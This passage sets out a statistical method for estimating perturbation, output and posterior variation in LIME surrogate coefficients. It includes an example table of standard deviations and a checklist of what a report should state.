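To estimate perturbation variation, the user can resample the rows with replacement, refit the surrogate to the averaged outputs, and repeat a few hundred times. The spread of the coefficients measures perturbation variation alone if the draws are shared, but with fresh draws it also includes output variation, whose variance the user has to subtract. If each input has only one fresh pass, a second pass on a few hundred inputs is enough to estimate the noise.

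With 1,000 balanced inputs, a typical misfit and output noise of 0.1 each, and $\tau=0.05$, the report for one coefficient would contain roughly these standard deviations:

| Variation | 20 shared draws | One fresh pass per input |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Output | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| Posterior | 0.050 | Not measured |

More passes reduce the output variation but not the posterior variation. A language model with fixed weights has no posterior draws to compare, so its report would not include the last row.

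The report should also state:

- the target function, and whether LIME received probabilities, logits or labels,
- the number of passes, whether the draws were fresh or shared, the batch size and all the seeds,
- the number of perturbed inputs, the kernel width, the penalty and the feature selection method,
- R-squared on perturbed inputs left out of the fit, together with the correlation between repeated outputs if the draws were fresh,
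- the results of deletion tests on new passes, compared with random sets of the same size and using at least two ways of removing features.

If LIME selects features, the user needs to repeat the whole LIME run several times to see how often the selection changes. With 10 runs, the user can estimate a coefficient's standard deviation to within about 24%, and with 50 runs, to within about 10%.
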